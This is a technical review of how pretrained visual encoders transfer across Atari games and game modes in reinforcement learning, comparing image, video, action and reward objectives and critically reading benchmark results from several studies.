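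R3M (Reusable Representations for Robot Manipulation) is a method for learning from videos of people doing tasks. Kim and colleagues found its original time-based loss difficult to train, so they used ATC with one extra negative, the screen six steps ahead. If this screen has a score of 2.5 with anchor A in the example, the bottom of the fraction grows by *e*^2.5 = 12.2, and A's loss rises from 0.35 to 0.71. The background and the brick pattern are usually nearly identical three and six steps ahead, so they don't help the encoder tell the two screens apart. To reduce this loss, the encoder has to keep information about how far things move in three steps.

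### Screens with actions

Behaviour cloning uses the same loss in pretraining as in adaptation, but in pretraining it copies DQN agents that are still being trained instead of experts. The encoder has to keep information that helps predict these agents' actions, such as the position of the cannon relative to the bombs, but may discard anything the agents ignored.

Inverse dynamics modelling works backwards from the result. Its loss is

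$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}}=-\log p(a_t\mid q_t,\,q_{t+1})$$

where *q*ₜ and *q*ₜ₊₁ are the neck's outputs for two consecutive screens, *a*ₜ is the action that the player took between them, and *p* is the probability that the head gives to that action. If the cannon moves left, the action was probably "left". The encoder therefore has to keep what the player controls, but it may discard the aliens.

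Rakelly and colleagues prove that an encoder can do perfectly on an objective of this kind and still lack information an agent needs to play well. They also tested this in a version of the fruit game without the gripper. They pretrained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them and trained agents on top. The agents using inverse-dynamics encoders learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. A separate network trained to read the fruit's position from the features made large errors, so the encoder had lost much of that information. The problem got worse when the researchers added random coloured circles to the background.

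SPR takes actions as input and predicts the features of the next four screens. The encoder has to keep what the player controls and anything else it can predict, such as falling bombs, but it may discard unpredictable detail. Rakelly and colleagues prove that a closely related objective retains enough information to play optimally under any reward function, provided that the data covers every state and optimisation is perfect. This guarantee applies to new rewards in the same game, not to a different game such as Assault.

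### Screens with actions and rewards

Conservative Q-learning learns action values from recorded play. In its usual form, the loss for one transition is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CQL}}=\Big(Q(o_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\max_{a}\bar{Q}(o_{t+1},a)\Big)^2+\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(o_t,a)}-Q(o_t,a_t)\Big)$$

*Q*(*o*,*a*) is the network's value estimate for action *a* on screen *o*. *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *r*ₜ are the recorded screen, action and reward, and *o*ₜ₊₁ is the next screen. *Q̄* is a slowly updated copy of the network, γ is the discount factor, and α is the weight of the second part. Kim and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1.

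The first part makes each value match the reward plus the best value on the next screen. The second part lowers the values of actions that the recorded player did not take. Without it, the network could overestimate such an action, and training would never correct the error, because the recording does not show what the action would have led to.

The second part is also a behaviour cloning loss. If we convert the values to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, it equals −log of the probability of the recorded action. CQL therefore adds a value-learning task to a mild form of cloning. The encoder has to keep information about both future rewards and the player's habits, but it may merge two screens if each action has the same value in both and the player behaves the same way. Kim and colleagues test one version that predicts a single value per action (CQL-M) and another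 that predicts a probability distribution over returns from −10 to 10 (CQL-D).

The Decision Transformer predicts the player's action at each step from the total reward still to come, the screen and the previous steps. Kim and colleagues give it sequences of eight steps. The reward total lets the network distinguish actions that preceded high scores from actions that preceded low ones, so at test time a user can specify a high total to get the actions associated with it. The encoder has to keep the visual information needed to make this distinction, but it may discard anything the network can infer from the earlier actions and rewards in the sequence.

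### The hypothesis about task-agnostic features

Kim and colleagues expect features learned from images or video alone to be task-agnostic, meaning they suit nearly any game. Features tied to actions and rewards should be task-specific. For example, features for the cannon and enemies in Space Invaders should help in Assault but not much in Surround. Rewards may narrow the features further, since one game might reward hitting enemies while another also penalises missed shots.

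The hypothesis predicts that image and video objectives will help on every new game, while the advantage of using actions and rewards will shrink as the new game becomes less similar to the pretraining games. The benchmark scores broadly follow this pattern.

However, the type of data only roughly indicates what an encoder learns. SPR counts as a demonstration method because it uses actions, but it predicts future screens, and nothing in its objective directly favours the features that matter for scoring. Behaviour cloning belongs to the same group but ignores the order of the screens, apart from the four stacked frames. The video objectives also depend partly on the task, because DQN agents trained on rewards produced the videos.

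Pretraining without rewards also doesn't guarantee that features will transfer to other games. Stooke and colleagues pretrained ATC encoders on seven Atari games and tested them, frozen, on an eighth. For most held-out games, agents did worse than with an encoder pretrained on that game, but still much better than with a random encoder. Pretraining on all eight games together also led to lower performance on three of them than pretraining on each game alone. A wider encoder recovered part of the loss, so limited capacity was part of the problem.

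### Looking inside the encoder

Kim and colleagues used Eigen-CAM to see which parts of the screen their encoders emphasise. Eigen-CAM computes the main pattern of variation across an encoder's feature maps (the first principal component) and shows its strength at each position as a heat map.

In Space Invaders, the maps for behaviour cloning and CQL-D concentrated on the player's cannon, while the map for ATC did not. The same difference appeared in Assault. In further examples, including Boxing and Pong, encoders pretrained on images alone had trouble picking out the important objects. The researchers take this as support for their view that objectives using actions and rewards teach an encoder to find the player, and that this ability carries over to similar games.

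The maps are suggestive but weak evidence of what each encoder learned. The examples come from one randomly chosen screen per game, and the researchers did not measure how well the bright regions match the objects. The encoder's output grid is 6 by 6, so a cannon and a nearby bomb can fall into the same cell. Each heat map shows only the strongest pattern, while the neck can use all 2,048 feature maps, so an encoder may represent the cannon's position accurately even if its heat map does not highlight the cannon.

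A more direct test is to train a small network to predict an object's position from the features, as Rakelly and colleagues did with the fruit. This only shows that the features contain this information. To show that it matters for transfer, researchers would also have to remove it and measure the effect on play.

### Values, policies and symmetry

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) examines which situations an agent's network represents as alike. It compares DQN, which learns action values, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and learns values only to help with that.

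Two situations can be alike in different ways. In Breakout, a ball falling on the left is roughly the mirror image of one falling on the right. The values are about the same, but the best actions are opposite. Formally, a symmetry of this kind pairs a mapping *g* on states with a mapping *h* on actions such that

$$T(s'\mid s,a)=T(g(s')\mid g(s),h(a)),\qquad R(s,a)=R(g(s),h(a))$$

Here *g* mirrors the screen and *h* swaps left and right. The researchers call this a Markov decision process (MDP) symmetry. They contrast it with policy symmetry, where two states have the same best action even if they otherwise have little in common.

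In the main experiment, a DQN and a PPO network with the same architecture both learned to solve a maze with six left-or-right choices on the way to a goal. The cosine similarity between each network's internal activations was then measured for every pair of states. DQN's activations were similar for pairs with MDP symmetry, while PPO's were similar for pairs with the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action also have MDP symmetry.

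DQN also differs from PPO in that it learns from stored past play rather than current play. A third method, SARSA(*n*), learns values like DQN but from current play like PPO. It showed the same symmetry as DQN, so the value objective is a more likely cause than the difference in data.

In this maze, states with MDP symmetry also have equal values, as the researchers acknowledge. DQN may therefore have learned only to represent values, which would produce the similarity even if it learned nothing more about the maze's structure.

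The result is also weaker in Pong, where the researchers compared screens with their top-to-bottom mirror images. DQN's activations were only slightly more similar for mirrored screens than for random pairs. PPO's activations were more similar for screens with the same action, but only near the end of the network and most clearly in the head. Researchers normally replace the head when they reuse an encoder, so they would lose the part of PPO's network that was most specific to actions.

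Halvagal and colleagues then tested transfer between Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. They trained an agent on one game for 10 million steps, gave it a new head and trained it on another game, with three random seeds per combination. They included QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, but did not measure its symmetries, which plausibly resemble DQN's.

In the table, the number before each arrow is the average score without pretraining on another game, and the number after it is the score with pretraining.

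| Pretraining game, then target game | DQN | QR-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, then Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 4.34 → 4.87 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders, then Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 4.34 → 4.73 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout, then Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 13.18 → 13.33 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders, then Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 13.18 → 11.79 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout, then Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | Unclear | 15.72 → 15.17 |
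| Pong, then Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 21.65 → 20.15 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

(The unclear entry is a contradiction in the published results, which list a drop from 21.65 to 4.15 as a gain of 0.84.)

DQN improved in five of six cases and PPO in one, though one of DQN's gains was just 0.02 points. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, DQN gained 0.9 points in Space Invaders after pretraining on Pong, with standard deviations above 2. DQN's Pong score halved after pretraining on Space Invaders, which is one of the clearest effects in the table. In a further test with a single seed, pretraining for 200 million steps instead of 10 million produced only neutral or negative transfer.

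Halvagal and colleagues suggest that DQN transfers better because it captures symmetries that the games share. Breakout and Space Invaders are both symmetric from left to right, while Pong is symmetric from top to bottom, which would explain why pretraining on Space Invaders prepared DQN badly for Pong. But Breakout has the same mismatch with Pong, and pretraining on it improved DQN slightly. Shared objects might explain this better, since Breakout and Pong both have a ball and a paddle. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and propose testing it by training PPO with an added loss that encourages MDP symmetry.

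If their explanation is right, it complicates the hypothesis of Kim and colleagues. DQN learns its features from rewards, so they should count as task-specific, yet they transferred better than PPO's. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because PPO also learns from rewards and neither DQN nor PPO was compared with an objective like ATC. What a value-based encoder learns may depend on how the rewards relate to the game's structure, and in a symmetric game that structure can be worth reusing.

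## Transfer to variants of the same game

The simplest test of transfer is zero-shot. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* reports what Farebrother, Machado and Bowling believed were the first published results on the alternative modes of Atari games. They trained DQN agents on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, which is 10 million decisions because the agent acts on every fifth frame, and then tested them on nine other versions without further training. For comparison, they trained separate DQN agents on each of the nine versions for the same number of frames.

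| Version | Default agent, unchanged | Default agent with regularisation, unchanged | Agent trained on this version | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, denser and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, the same with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway, varying vehicle speeds | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |
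| Hero, starting at level 10 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 326.1 | 12.0 |
| Breakout, invisible wall | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider cannon | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

The scores are averages over five runs. The last column is a baseline labelled "best action", which appears to be the score from repeating whichever joystick move works best. (The version with invisible aliens is mode 9, so its shields should move too.)

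In eight of the nine versions, the unchanged agent scored well below the agent trained on that version. In the remaining one, neither agent learned to cross the road. In the Freeway version with denser traffic, repeating a single action, presumably "up", gets the chicken across about five times. The unchanged agent managed only 0.2 crossings, so whatever it had learned about dodging cars lowered its score there.

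One variant of Freeway uses the same pictures as the default but makes some cars speed up and slow down, and the agent's score fell from 31.4 to 15.8. In Hero, where the player explores mazes to rescue miners, the default agent got as far as level 3 or 4 but scored almost nothing when it started at level 5. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorised routes, since level 5 adds few new mechanics. However, the agent had also never seen the level 5 maze, which might be enough to explain the result.

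### Does the agent overfit?

To see when transfer began to suffer, Farebrother and colleagues saved the agent every 500,000 frames and tested each copy on the other versions. In the Freeway version with denser traffic, scores rose at first, then fell as the agent kept training on the default game. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a network becomes so tailored to its training data that it does worse on other data. The other games showed no clear peak.

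The researchers then tried two standard remedies from supervised learning. Dropout sets a random share of the network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely on a few of them. They used 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the layer after those. The other remedy, ℓ₂ regularisation, penalises large weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DQN}}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

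Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, was 10⁻⁴.

The unchanged agent benefited somewhat in Freeway and in two versions of Space Invaders, and little or not at all elsewhere. The Space Invaders gains are uncertain because the averages of 456 and 290 have standard deviations of 221 and 258. In the two Freeway versions with denser traffic, the regularised agent beat the agents trained on those versions, but it did only about as well as repeating a single action. The researchers also chose the regularisation strength using two of the three Freeway versions, so the other games are a fairer test.

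Regularisation also made the agent worse at the default game, lowering its Breakout score from 72.5 to 34.1. When the wall became invisible, the regularised agent kept 91% of its default score and the ordinary agent kept only 60%, but the ordinary agent still scored more points. An agent can therefore keep most of its score when the game changes because its default score was low.

### All 72 versions

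Rusu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on every version of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. Their agent, Rainbow-IQN, is a successor to DQN that learns a distribution of returns for each action. The scores below are percentages of a specialist's score. A specialist is an agent trained on the tested version for 200 million emulator steps, choosing a new action every fourth step.

The table gives results for versions with one change from the default, then the median over all altered versions of each game. The first results column shows the default specialist with no further training. The other two show results after 10 million steps of training on the new version, starting either from random weights or from the default specialist.

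| Game | Change | Unchanged | 10M steps from scratch | 10M steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Moving shields | 26% | 15% | 540% |
| Space Invaders | Zigzagging bombs | 55% | 12% | 125% |
| Space Invaders | Fast bombs | 15% | 9% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Invisible aliens | 33% | 42% | 80% |
| Space Invaders | Wider cannon | 5% | 16% | 77% |
| **Space Invaders** | **Median of 31 versions** | **9%** | **16%** | **64%** |
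| Breakout | Steerable ball | 51% | 1% | 98% |
| Breakout | Catchable ball | 67% | 2% | 109% |
| Breakout | Invisible wall | 9% | 2% | 28% |
| Breakout | Timed | 163% | 115% | 156% |
| Breakout | Breakthru | 82% | 53% | 100% |
| Breakout | Narrower paddle | 55% | 9% | 127% |
| **Breakout** | **Median of 23 versions** | **58%** | **38%** | **100%** |
| Freeway | Thick traffic | 1% | 23% | 91% |
| Freeway | Thicker traffic | 0% | 18% | 41% |
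| Freeway | Thickest traffic | 1% | 34% | 76% |
| Freeway | Random speeds | 55% | 66% | 74% |
| Freeway | Harsher collisions | 100% | 51% | 101% |
| **Freeway** | **Median of 15 versions** | **3%** | **27%** | **57%** |

(The medians are calculated from the published scores. The published Breakout table numbers its versions from 0 to 11, and the rows here assume that they follow the order of the experiment's design, which fits what the text says about individual versions.)

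Zero on this scale means no points, whereas on many normalised scales it means a random player's score. Kim and colleagues list 148 points for a random player in the default version of Space Invaders, about 7% of the specialist's 2,168. A random player's score would differ between versions, but with a median of 9%, the unchanged agent probably did little better than random play in many of them.

The Freeway results agree closely with the earlier ones. The DQN agent made 0.2 crossings in heavy traffic and 15.8 with varying speeds. The default specialist, a more advanced agent trained on four times as many frames, made 0.4 and 18.3. Neither the longer training nor the better algorithm seems to have made the agent much more adaptable.

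### Which changes matter most

Rusu and colleagues used an analysis of variance to work out which factors affected the unchanged agent's scores. This method compares the variation linked to a factor with the variation between runs on the same version:

$$F=\frac{SS_{\text{factor}}/df_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{residual}}/df_{\text{residual}}}$$

*SS* is a sum of squared differences, and *df* (degrees of freedom) is the number of independent comparisons in that sum. For the wider cannon in Space Invaders, *F* is (1.66 million / 1) / (333,000 / 64), or about 319. If the cannon made no difference, *F* would be around 1.

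Fast bombs had an *F* of 251, invisible aliens 208 and moving shields 117. Zigzagging bombs had the lowest *F*, 6.5, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Freeway, traffic density had the strongest effect (*F* = 1,524), followed by vehicle speeds (212) and the difficulty switch (16). In Breakout, the rules (standard, timed or Breakthru) had an *F* of 477, compared with 182 for the paddle and 178 for the extras.

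The Breakout result is partly an artefact of analysing raw points. Specialists averaged 386 points in Breakthru, 265 in the default game and 72 in the timed version, so the rules would change the raw scores even if every agent transferred equally well. Relative to the specialists' scores, the rules seem to hinder transfer fairly little. Freeway doesn't have this problem, since its specialists all scored between 25 and 34.

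A more general reason to treat the exact values of *F* with caution is that each version has three runs, chosen as the best three from a search over training settings. These runs may resemble each other more than typical runs do, which would make every factor look stronger.

In Breakout, the two changes together lowered the agent's score more than their separate effects would predict. The agent reached 55% of the specialist's score with only the narrower paddle and 51% with only the steerable ball. If each change had cut the score by the same proportion when combined, the agent would have reached 28% with both, but it reached 13%.

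In Space Invaders, the interactions often go the other way. The wider cannon alone left the agent with 5%, and adding invisible aliens left it with 8%. Once one change has ruined the agent's play, a second can do little more damage. The effect of a visual change can also depend on the rules. An invisible wall left the agent with 9% in standard Breakout but 51% in Breakthru, where the ball ploughs through the bricks wherever the player aims it.

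### When the transferred agent beats the specialist

Timed Breakout is an exception to the pattern. The default agent beat the specialist in four of the eight timed versions, though it had not trained on any of them. In the plain timed version, it scored 117 points and the specialist scored 72.

The transfer looks remarkable partly because the specialists were weak. Agents trained from scratch for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the specialists' training, beat them in five of the eight timed versions. Rusu and colleagues call the specialists' low scores here their most surprising result. Some of the default agent's advantage still seems real, since it scored 117 points in the plain timed version, compared with 82 for the agent trained for 10 million steps.

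The default game is often not the best source, so Rusu and colleagues also took the three specialists from other versions that transferred best to each version and picked one of the three at random to play each episode. The median score was above 40% in every game. This is a big improvement in Space Invaders and Freeway, but choosing the three requires first testing every specialist on the new version. Picking at random from all the specialists did worse than the default agent in Breakout.

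Another option is to pretrain one agent on several versions of a game and fine-tune it on others, as Taiga and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues cite their work in support of using diverse pretraining data.

### Telling a vision problem from a policy problem

A low score alone doesn't show whether an unchanged agent misread the new screen or chose moves that no longer work, but comparing versions of the game gives some evidence.

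The Freeway variant with harsher collisions looks the same as the default game, and the default agent's score did not drop. The agent made 33 crossings, so cars probably seldom hit it and the harsher penalty rarely applied.

Fast bombs also seem to be a policy problem. The default agent scored 15% when the bombs sped up, while the specialist for fast bombs scored 1,278 points in the default game, or 59% of the default specialist's score. This makes sense if timing is the difficulty, because an agent that can dodge fast bombs has more than enough time to dodge slow ones.

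With the wider cannon, by contrast, agents transferred poorly in both directions. The default agent scored 5% with the wide cannon, and the wide-cannon specialist scored 319 points, or 15%, in the default game. The default game should be easier for the specialist because the cannon is a smaller target there, so the low score suggests that the network handles an unfamiliar cannon size badly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a different width might also require the agent to line up its shots differently.

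The strongest evidence of a vision problem comes from the Breakout variant with an invisible wall, where the default agent's score dropped from 265 to 22. The ball and paddle looked the same as before, and the specialist for this variant scored 247 without seeing the bricks, so most of the loss probably came from how the network responded to a screen with no wall.

Breakthru changes the game's rules more than the invisible wall does, but the invisible wall affected a fixed agent much more. The default agent kept 82% of its score in Breakthru. However, Breakthru is a forgiving version, in which agents trained from scratch for 10 million steps scored 203 points, compared with 7 in the default game.

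The DQN agent still scored 43 points when the wall disappeared, about twice as many as the much stronger Rainbow-IQN agent. Longer training on the default game may have made Rainbow-IQN depend more on seeing the bricks, which would be the same kind of overfitting as in Freeway. But the two agents also differ in their algorithms and settings, so this is only a guess.

### Ten million steps of further training

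The default specialist transfers much better once it can train on the altered version. When Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights, it beat an agent trained from scratch for the same amount of time in 67 of the 69 altered versions.

One of the two exceptions is a timed version of Breakout with a narrower paddle and an invisible wall, where the difference was small (68 points against 75). The other is a version of Freeway with thicker traffic and harsher collisions, where the fine-tuned agent never crossed the road and agents from scratch averaged 0.7 crossings. The fine-tuned agent probably didn't lack useful features, since fine-tuning reached about 24 crossings in even denser traffic with the same penalty. It may never have reached the far side during training, which would have left it with no reward to learn from.

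An agent's performance on a variant before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of its performance afterward. Fine-tuning raised performance from 5% to 77% with the wider cannon and from 1% to 91% in thick traffic. Training from scratch reached only 16% and 23%, so the old weights were useful even though the unchanged agent had failed. With the invisible wall, the agent started at a similar 9%, but fine-tuning raised it only to 28%.

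The percentages above 100 show that the specialists are a weak baseline. When Rusu and colleagues trained the default Space Invaders agent for another 10 million steps on the default game, its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. They don't explain the jump, but they had searched for new training settings before fine-tuning, including different learning rates and looser limits on the size of each update. These settings may have let an agent that had stopped improving make progress again. The 540% with moving shields could have the same cause. If so, some of the gain from fine-tuning comes from better settings rather than transfer.

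The comparison with training from scratch also doesn't count the 200 million steps used to train the default specialist. Leaving them out is reasonable if the specialist already exists or if many versions will share it. Farebrother and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They trained DQN agents for 50 million frames on the default game and then 50 million on the new version, and compared them with agents trained for all 100 million frames on the new version.

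With regularisation, the fine-tuned agents outscored agents trained from scratch in six of the nine versions, and in eight when the latter trained for only 50 million frames. Regularisation therefore helped fine-tuned agents more than it had helped unchanged ones. In Hero, agents fine-tuned without regularisation scored lower than those trained from scratch (497 points against 1,425 from level 5, and 93 against 326 from level 10), which is negative transfer. Regularisation raised the fine-tuned scores to 4,105 and 211, so starting from scratch remained better for level 10. The runs from level 5 varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2,200 points.

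### Is it the encoder that transfers?

Fine-tuning a whole agent doesn't show which part of it was useful. To investigate this, Farebrother and colleagues reused only DQN's encoder, its three convolutional layers, and started the later layers from random weights. They then trained all the layers on the new version. Each cell in the table gives the scores after 10 million and 50 million frames. The reused weights come from regularised agents.

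| Version | From scratch | Encoder reused | Whole network reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, denser and faster traffic | 0.0 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 20.2 / 25.4 |
| Freeway, the same with harsher collisions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 25.4 |
| Freeway, varying vehicle speeds | 4.4 / 29.9 | 7.3 / 30.4 | 22.6 / 32.2 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 327 / 1,425 | 405 / 1,949 | 323 / 4,105 |
| Hero, starting at level 10 | 116 / 326 | 232 / 455 | 85 / 211 |
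| Breakout, invisible wall | 17.7 / 67.6 | 4.3 / 63.7 | 48.2 / 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 204 / 754 | 669 / 998 | 702 / 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider cannon | 194 / 699 | 610 / 836 | 657 / 920 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 173 / 518 | 436 / 581 | 519 / 583 |

In Space Invaders, most of the early benefit came from the encoder. After 10 million frames, reusing it alone gave 76% to 93% of the gain from reusing the whole network. This range includes the version with the wider cannon, where the unchanged agent had done no better than repeating one action. The encoder's features must have been either still usable or quick to retrain, even if the layers above had not been using them correctly.

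The results in Freeway were nearly the reverse. With denser traffic, reusing the encoder did not help, while reusing the whole network led to 20 crossings within 10 million frames. The only reward in Freeway comes from reaching the other side, and an agent with newly initialized later layers rarely gets there by chance. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the old network mainly contributed a tendency to walk up rather than visual features, and that this tendency let the agent find rewards early.

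The paper concludes that reusing the whole network is consistently better, but its results for Hero from level 10 contradict this. Reusing only the encoder gave the highest score there (455) and reusing the whole network gave the lowest (211), so the old policy seems to have hindered learning. In Breakout with an invisible wall, the reused encoder did worse than training from scratch at first and had roughly caught up by the end. An encoder that had learned to rely on bricks was perhaps a worse starting point than random weights.

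### Frozen encoders from many games

In these experiments the encoder learned from a single game and could keep learning on the new version. Kim and colleagues instead kept their 50-game encoders frozen when testing them on altered modes of 21 games, and trained only a new neck and head. The encoders pretrained with rewards did best, as they had on the original games. The researchers conclude that changing the mode leaves a game's reward function largely unchanged, and that testing on an altered mode is not significantly different from testing on the original game.

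The two kinds of test keep different parts of the agent, which can explain why this result differs from the collapse of the unchanged agents. An unchanged agent keeps its old value estimates, whereas Kim and colleagues replace the layers that would carry them over. An encoder can thus still be useful on a new version of a game where the old policy fails.

The Space Invaders results with a reused encoder support this explanation. The results with the invisible wall show its limits, because that change affects the information available to the encoder.

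It is harder to tell how familiar the altered modes were to the frozen encoders, because scores on those modes can't be compared directly with scores on the original games. Kim and colleagues scaled scores on the altered modes by those of a Rainbow agent after 2 million steps, but used published DQN scores to scale the original games. It is also unclear what some of the changes were. The paper lists mode 7 of Breakout, but Breakout's mode numbers go up in fours, so the listed numbers may be positions in a list rather than actual mode numbers.

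*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022) also found that an encoder pretrained with rewards transfers well to new variants of its training games. The researchers used conservative Q-learning to train one network of up to 80 million parameters on recordings of DQN agents playing 40 games. They then reused the encoder and replaced the fully connected layers after it. According to the paper, the encoder allowed fast online learning on the new variants and improved on the leading methods for learning representations. Because training such large networks takes a lot of compute, the main experiments used a single random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

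## Transfer to different games: the Atari Pre-training Benchmark

A different game usually needs a different policy, so an agent that moves to another game can reuse little besides its encoder. Kim and colleagues' Atari Pre-training Benchmark tests which pretraining objectives produce an encoder worth reusing, on the 50 pretraining games, the ten near games and the five far games.

### How the test works

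For each objective, Kim and colleagues train a new ResNet-50 on the same 10 million transitions and freeze it. They then train a new neck and head for each game, either by behavioral cloning on 50,000 expert frames or by 50,000 steps of online learning, and repeat this with three random seeds. With 11 pretrained encoders, one random encoder, 65 games, two ways of learning and three seeds, there are 4,680 training runs.

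The expert frames for the familiar and near games come from the last stage of five DQN runs, with 10,000 frames from each run, so a clone imitates five agents. For each far game, they come from a single Rainbow agent. The pretraining data covers only the first fifth of DQN's training, so even in a familiar game the expert may reach screens that are rare or missing in that data.

The paper describes the three runs as part of the adaptation stage, which suggests that each objective had only one pretraining run. If so, the spread between runs does not include random variation from pretraining.

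### What stays the same for every objective

The encoders all use the same dataset and main network, so neither can explain why one encoder transfers better than another. The games, expert frames and adaptation settings are also the same for every encoder.

The amount of training still varies between objectives. Most get 100 passes over the data, which is about 2 million updates. The Decision Transformer gets 12 passes and SPR gets 25, both with smaller batches. Inverse dynamics stops early after 30 passes and CURL after 20. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) instead gives every objective 80,000 updates, but the amount of computation still differs because some objectives process more frames or need extra network parts.

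These differences matter most for the comparison between images and video. CURL and ATC have nearly the same loss, but CURL stopped early and had a base learning rate a hundred times smaller than ATC's (0.000003 against 0.0003), so a difference in their results may not be due to video alone. Those settings may have been the best available for CURL, but its encoder could also be undertrained. The two masking methods, MAE and SiamMAE, allow a fairer comparison because they share the learning rate, the number of passes and the size of the added layers.

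### The scores

The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of all runs so that a few extreme games cannot dominate the result. A score of 0 matches a random player and 1 matches a reference agent. "Cloning" and "online" are the two ways of adapting to the target game, and ID stands for the 50 in-distribution games.

| Pretraining data | Objective | Cloning, ID | Cloning, near | Cloning, far | Online, ID | Online, near | Online, far |
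|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random encoder | −0.008 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Images | MAE | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.264 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.041 |
| Images | CURL | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.355 | 0.080 | 0.102 | 0.135 |
| Video | ATC | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.537 | 0.069 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| Video | SiamMAE | 0.221 | 0.144 | 0.496 | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| Video | R3M-style loss | 0.220 | 0.161 | 0.483 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
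| Actions | Behaviour cloning | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.440 | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.074 |
| Actions | SPR | 0.266 | 0.158 | 0.396 | 0.159 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Actions | Inverse dynamics | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.532 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| Actions and rewards | Decision Transformer | 0.283 | 0.209 | 0.419 | 0.114 | 0.095 | 0.139 |
| Actions and rewards | CQL-M | 0.330 | 0.203 | 0.390 | 0.194 | 0.176 | 0.073 |
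| Actions and rewards | CQL-D | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.486 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.064 |

Only scores within the same column are comparable. The reference agent is a trained DQN agent for the ID and near games, but a Rainbow agent after 2 million steps for the far games, so ATC's 0.537 on far games can't be compared with CQL-M's 0.330 on ID games. The ID and near columns use the same type of reference agent but contain different games, some of which are easier to learn in 50,000 frames. The random encoder scores higher on the near games than on the ID games.

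In Breakout, one of the pretraining games, the agent with a random encoder scores 1.1 points after cloning, slightly less than a random player. The score is 1.3 with MAE, 7.0 with ATC, 22.5 with behaviour cloning and 41.2 with CQL-M. Even with the best frozen encoder, the agent scores less than half the DQN reference of 96.2.

### Do the conclusions hold?

Kim and colleagues draw their main conclusions about types of pretraining data rather than single objectives. The next table averages the scores above within each type. These averages were calculated from the published scores and do not come from the paper. Kim and colleagues also describe a combination of SPR and inverse dynamics, and their code repository, dojeon-ai's *Atari Pre-training Benchmark (Atari-PB)*, has a script for it, but the published tables don't include its scores, so the average for actions covers three objectives.

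| Pretraining data | Cloning, ID | Cloning, near | Cloning, far | Online, ID | Online, near | Online, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.309 | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Video | 0.193 | 0.156 | 0.505 | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| Actions | 0.248 | 0.203 | 0.456 | 0.138 | 0.142 | 0.102 |
| Actions and rewards | 0.310 | 0.201 | 0.432 | 0.165 | 0.143 | 0.092 |

The safest conclusion is that pretraining produces more useful features than random weights. All 11 pretrained encoders beat the random encoder in all six columns. The margin is sometimes tiny, as with MAE on near games (0.027 against 0.025 after cloning), and the advantage does not hold in every game.

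How much a win over a random encoder shows depends on why the random encoder does badly. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained small Pong agents on top of frozen random encoders. On normal screens, none reached a training score of 18 within 50 million steps. After Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame, all reached it within 5 million. The random features evidently contained enough information to play Pong, but the bright, mostly constant background had shut down most of the units in the next layer. The benchmark's encoders may suffer less from this problem because their network includes normalisation layers. In Breakout, random encoders still did much worse than a trained encoder after Norton's fix. Still, a random encoder can do badly partly because of the scale and position of its outputs, not only because of what it fails to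 detect.

The results after cloning support Kim and colleagues' claim that video is better than images. Every video encoder beats both image encoders on all three groups of games. SiamMAE against MAE is the fairer comparison, and SiamMAE wins by a wide margin on each group. The results with online learning are mixed. CURL beats ATC on familiar games, and it beats all three video encoders on far games.

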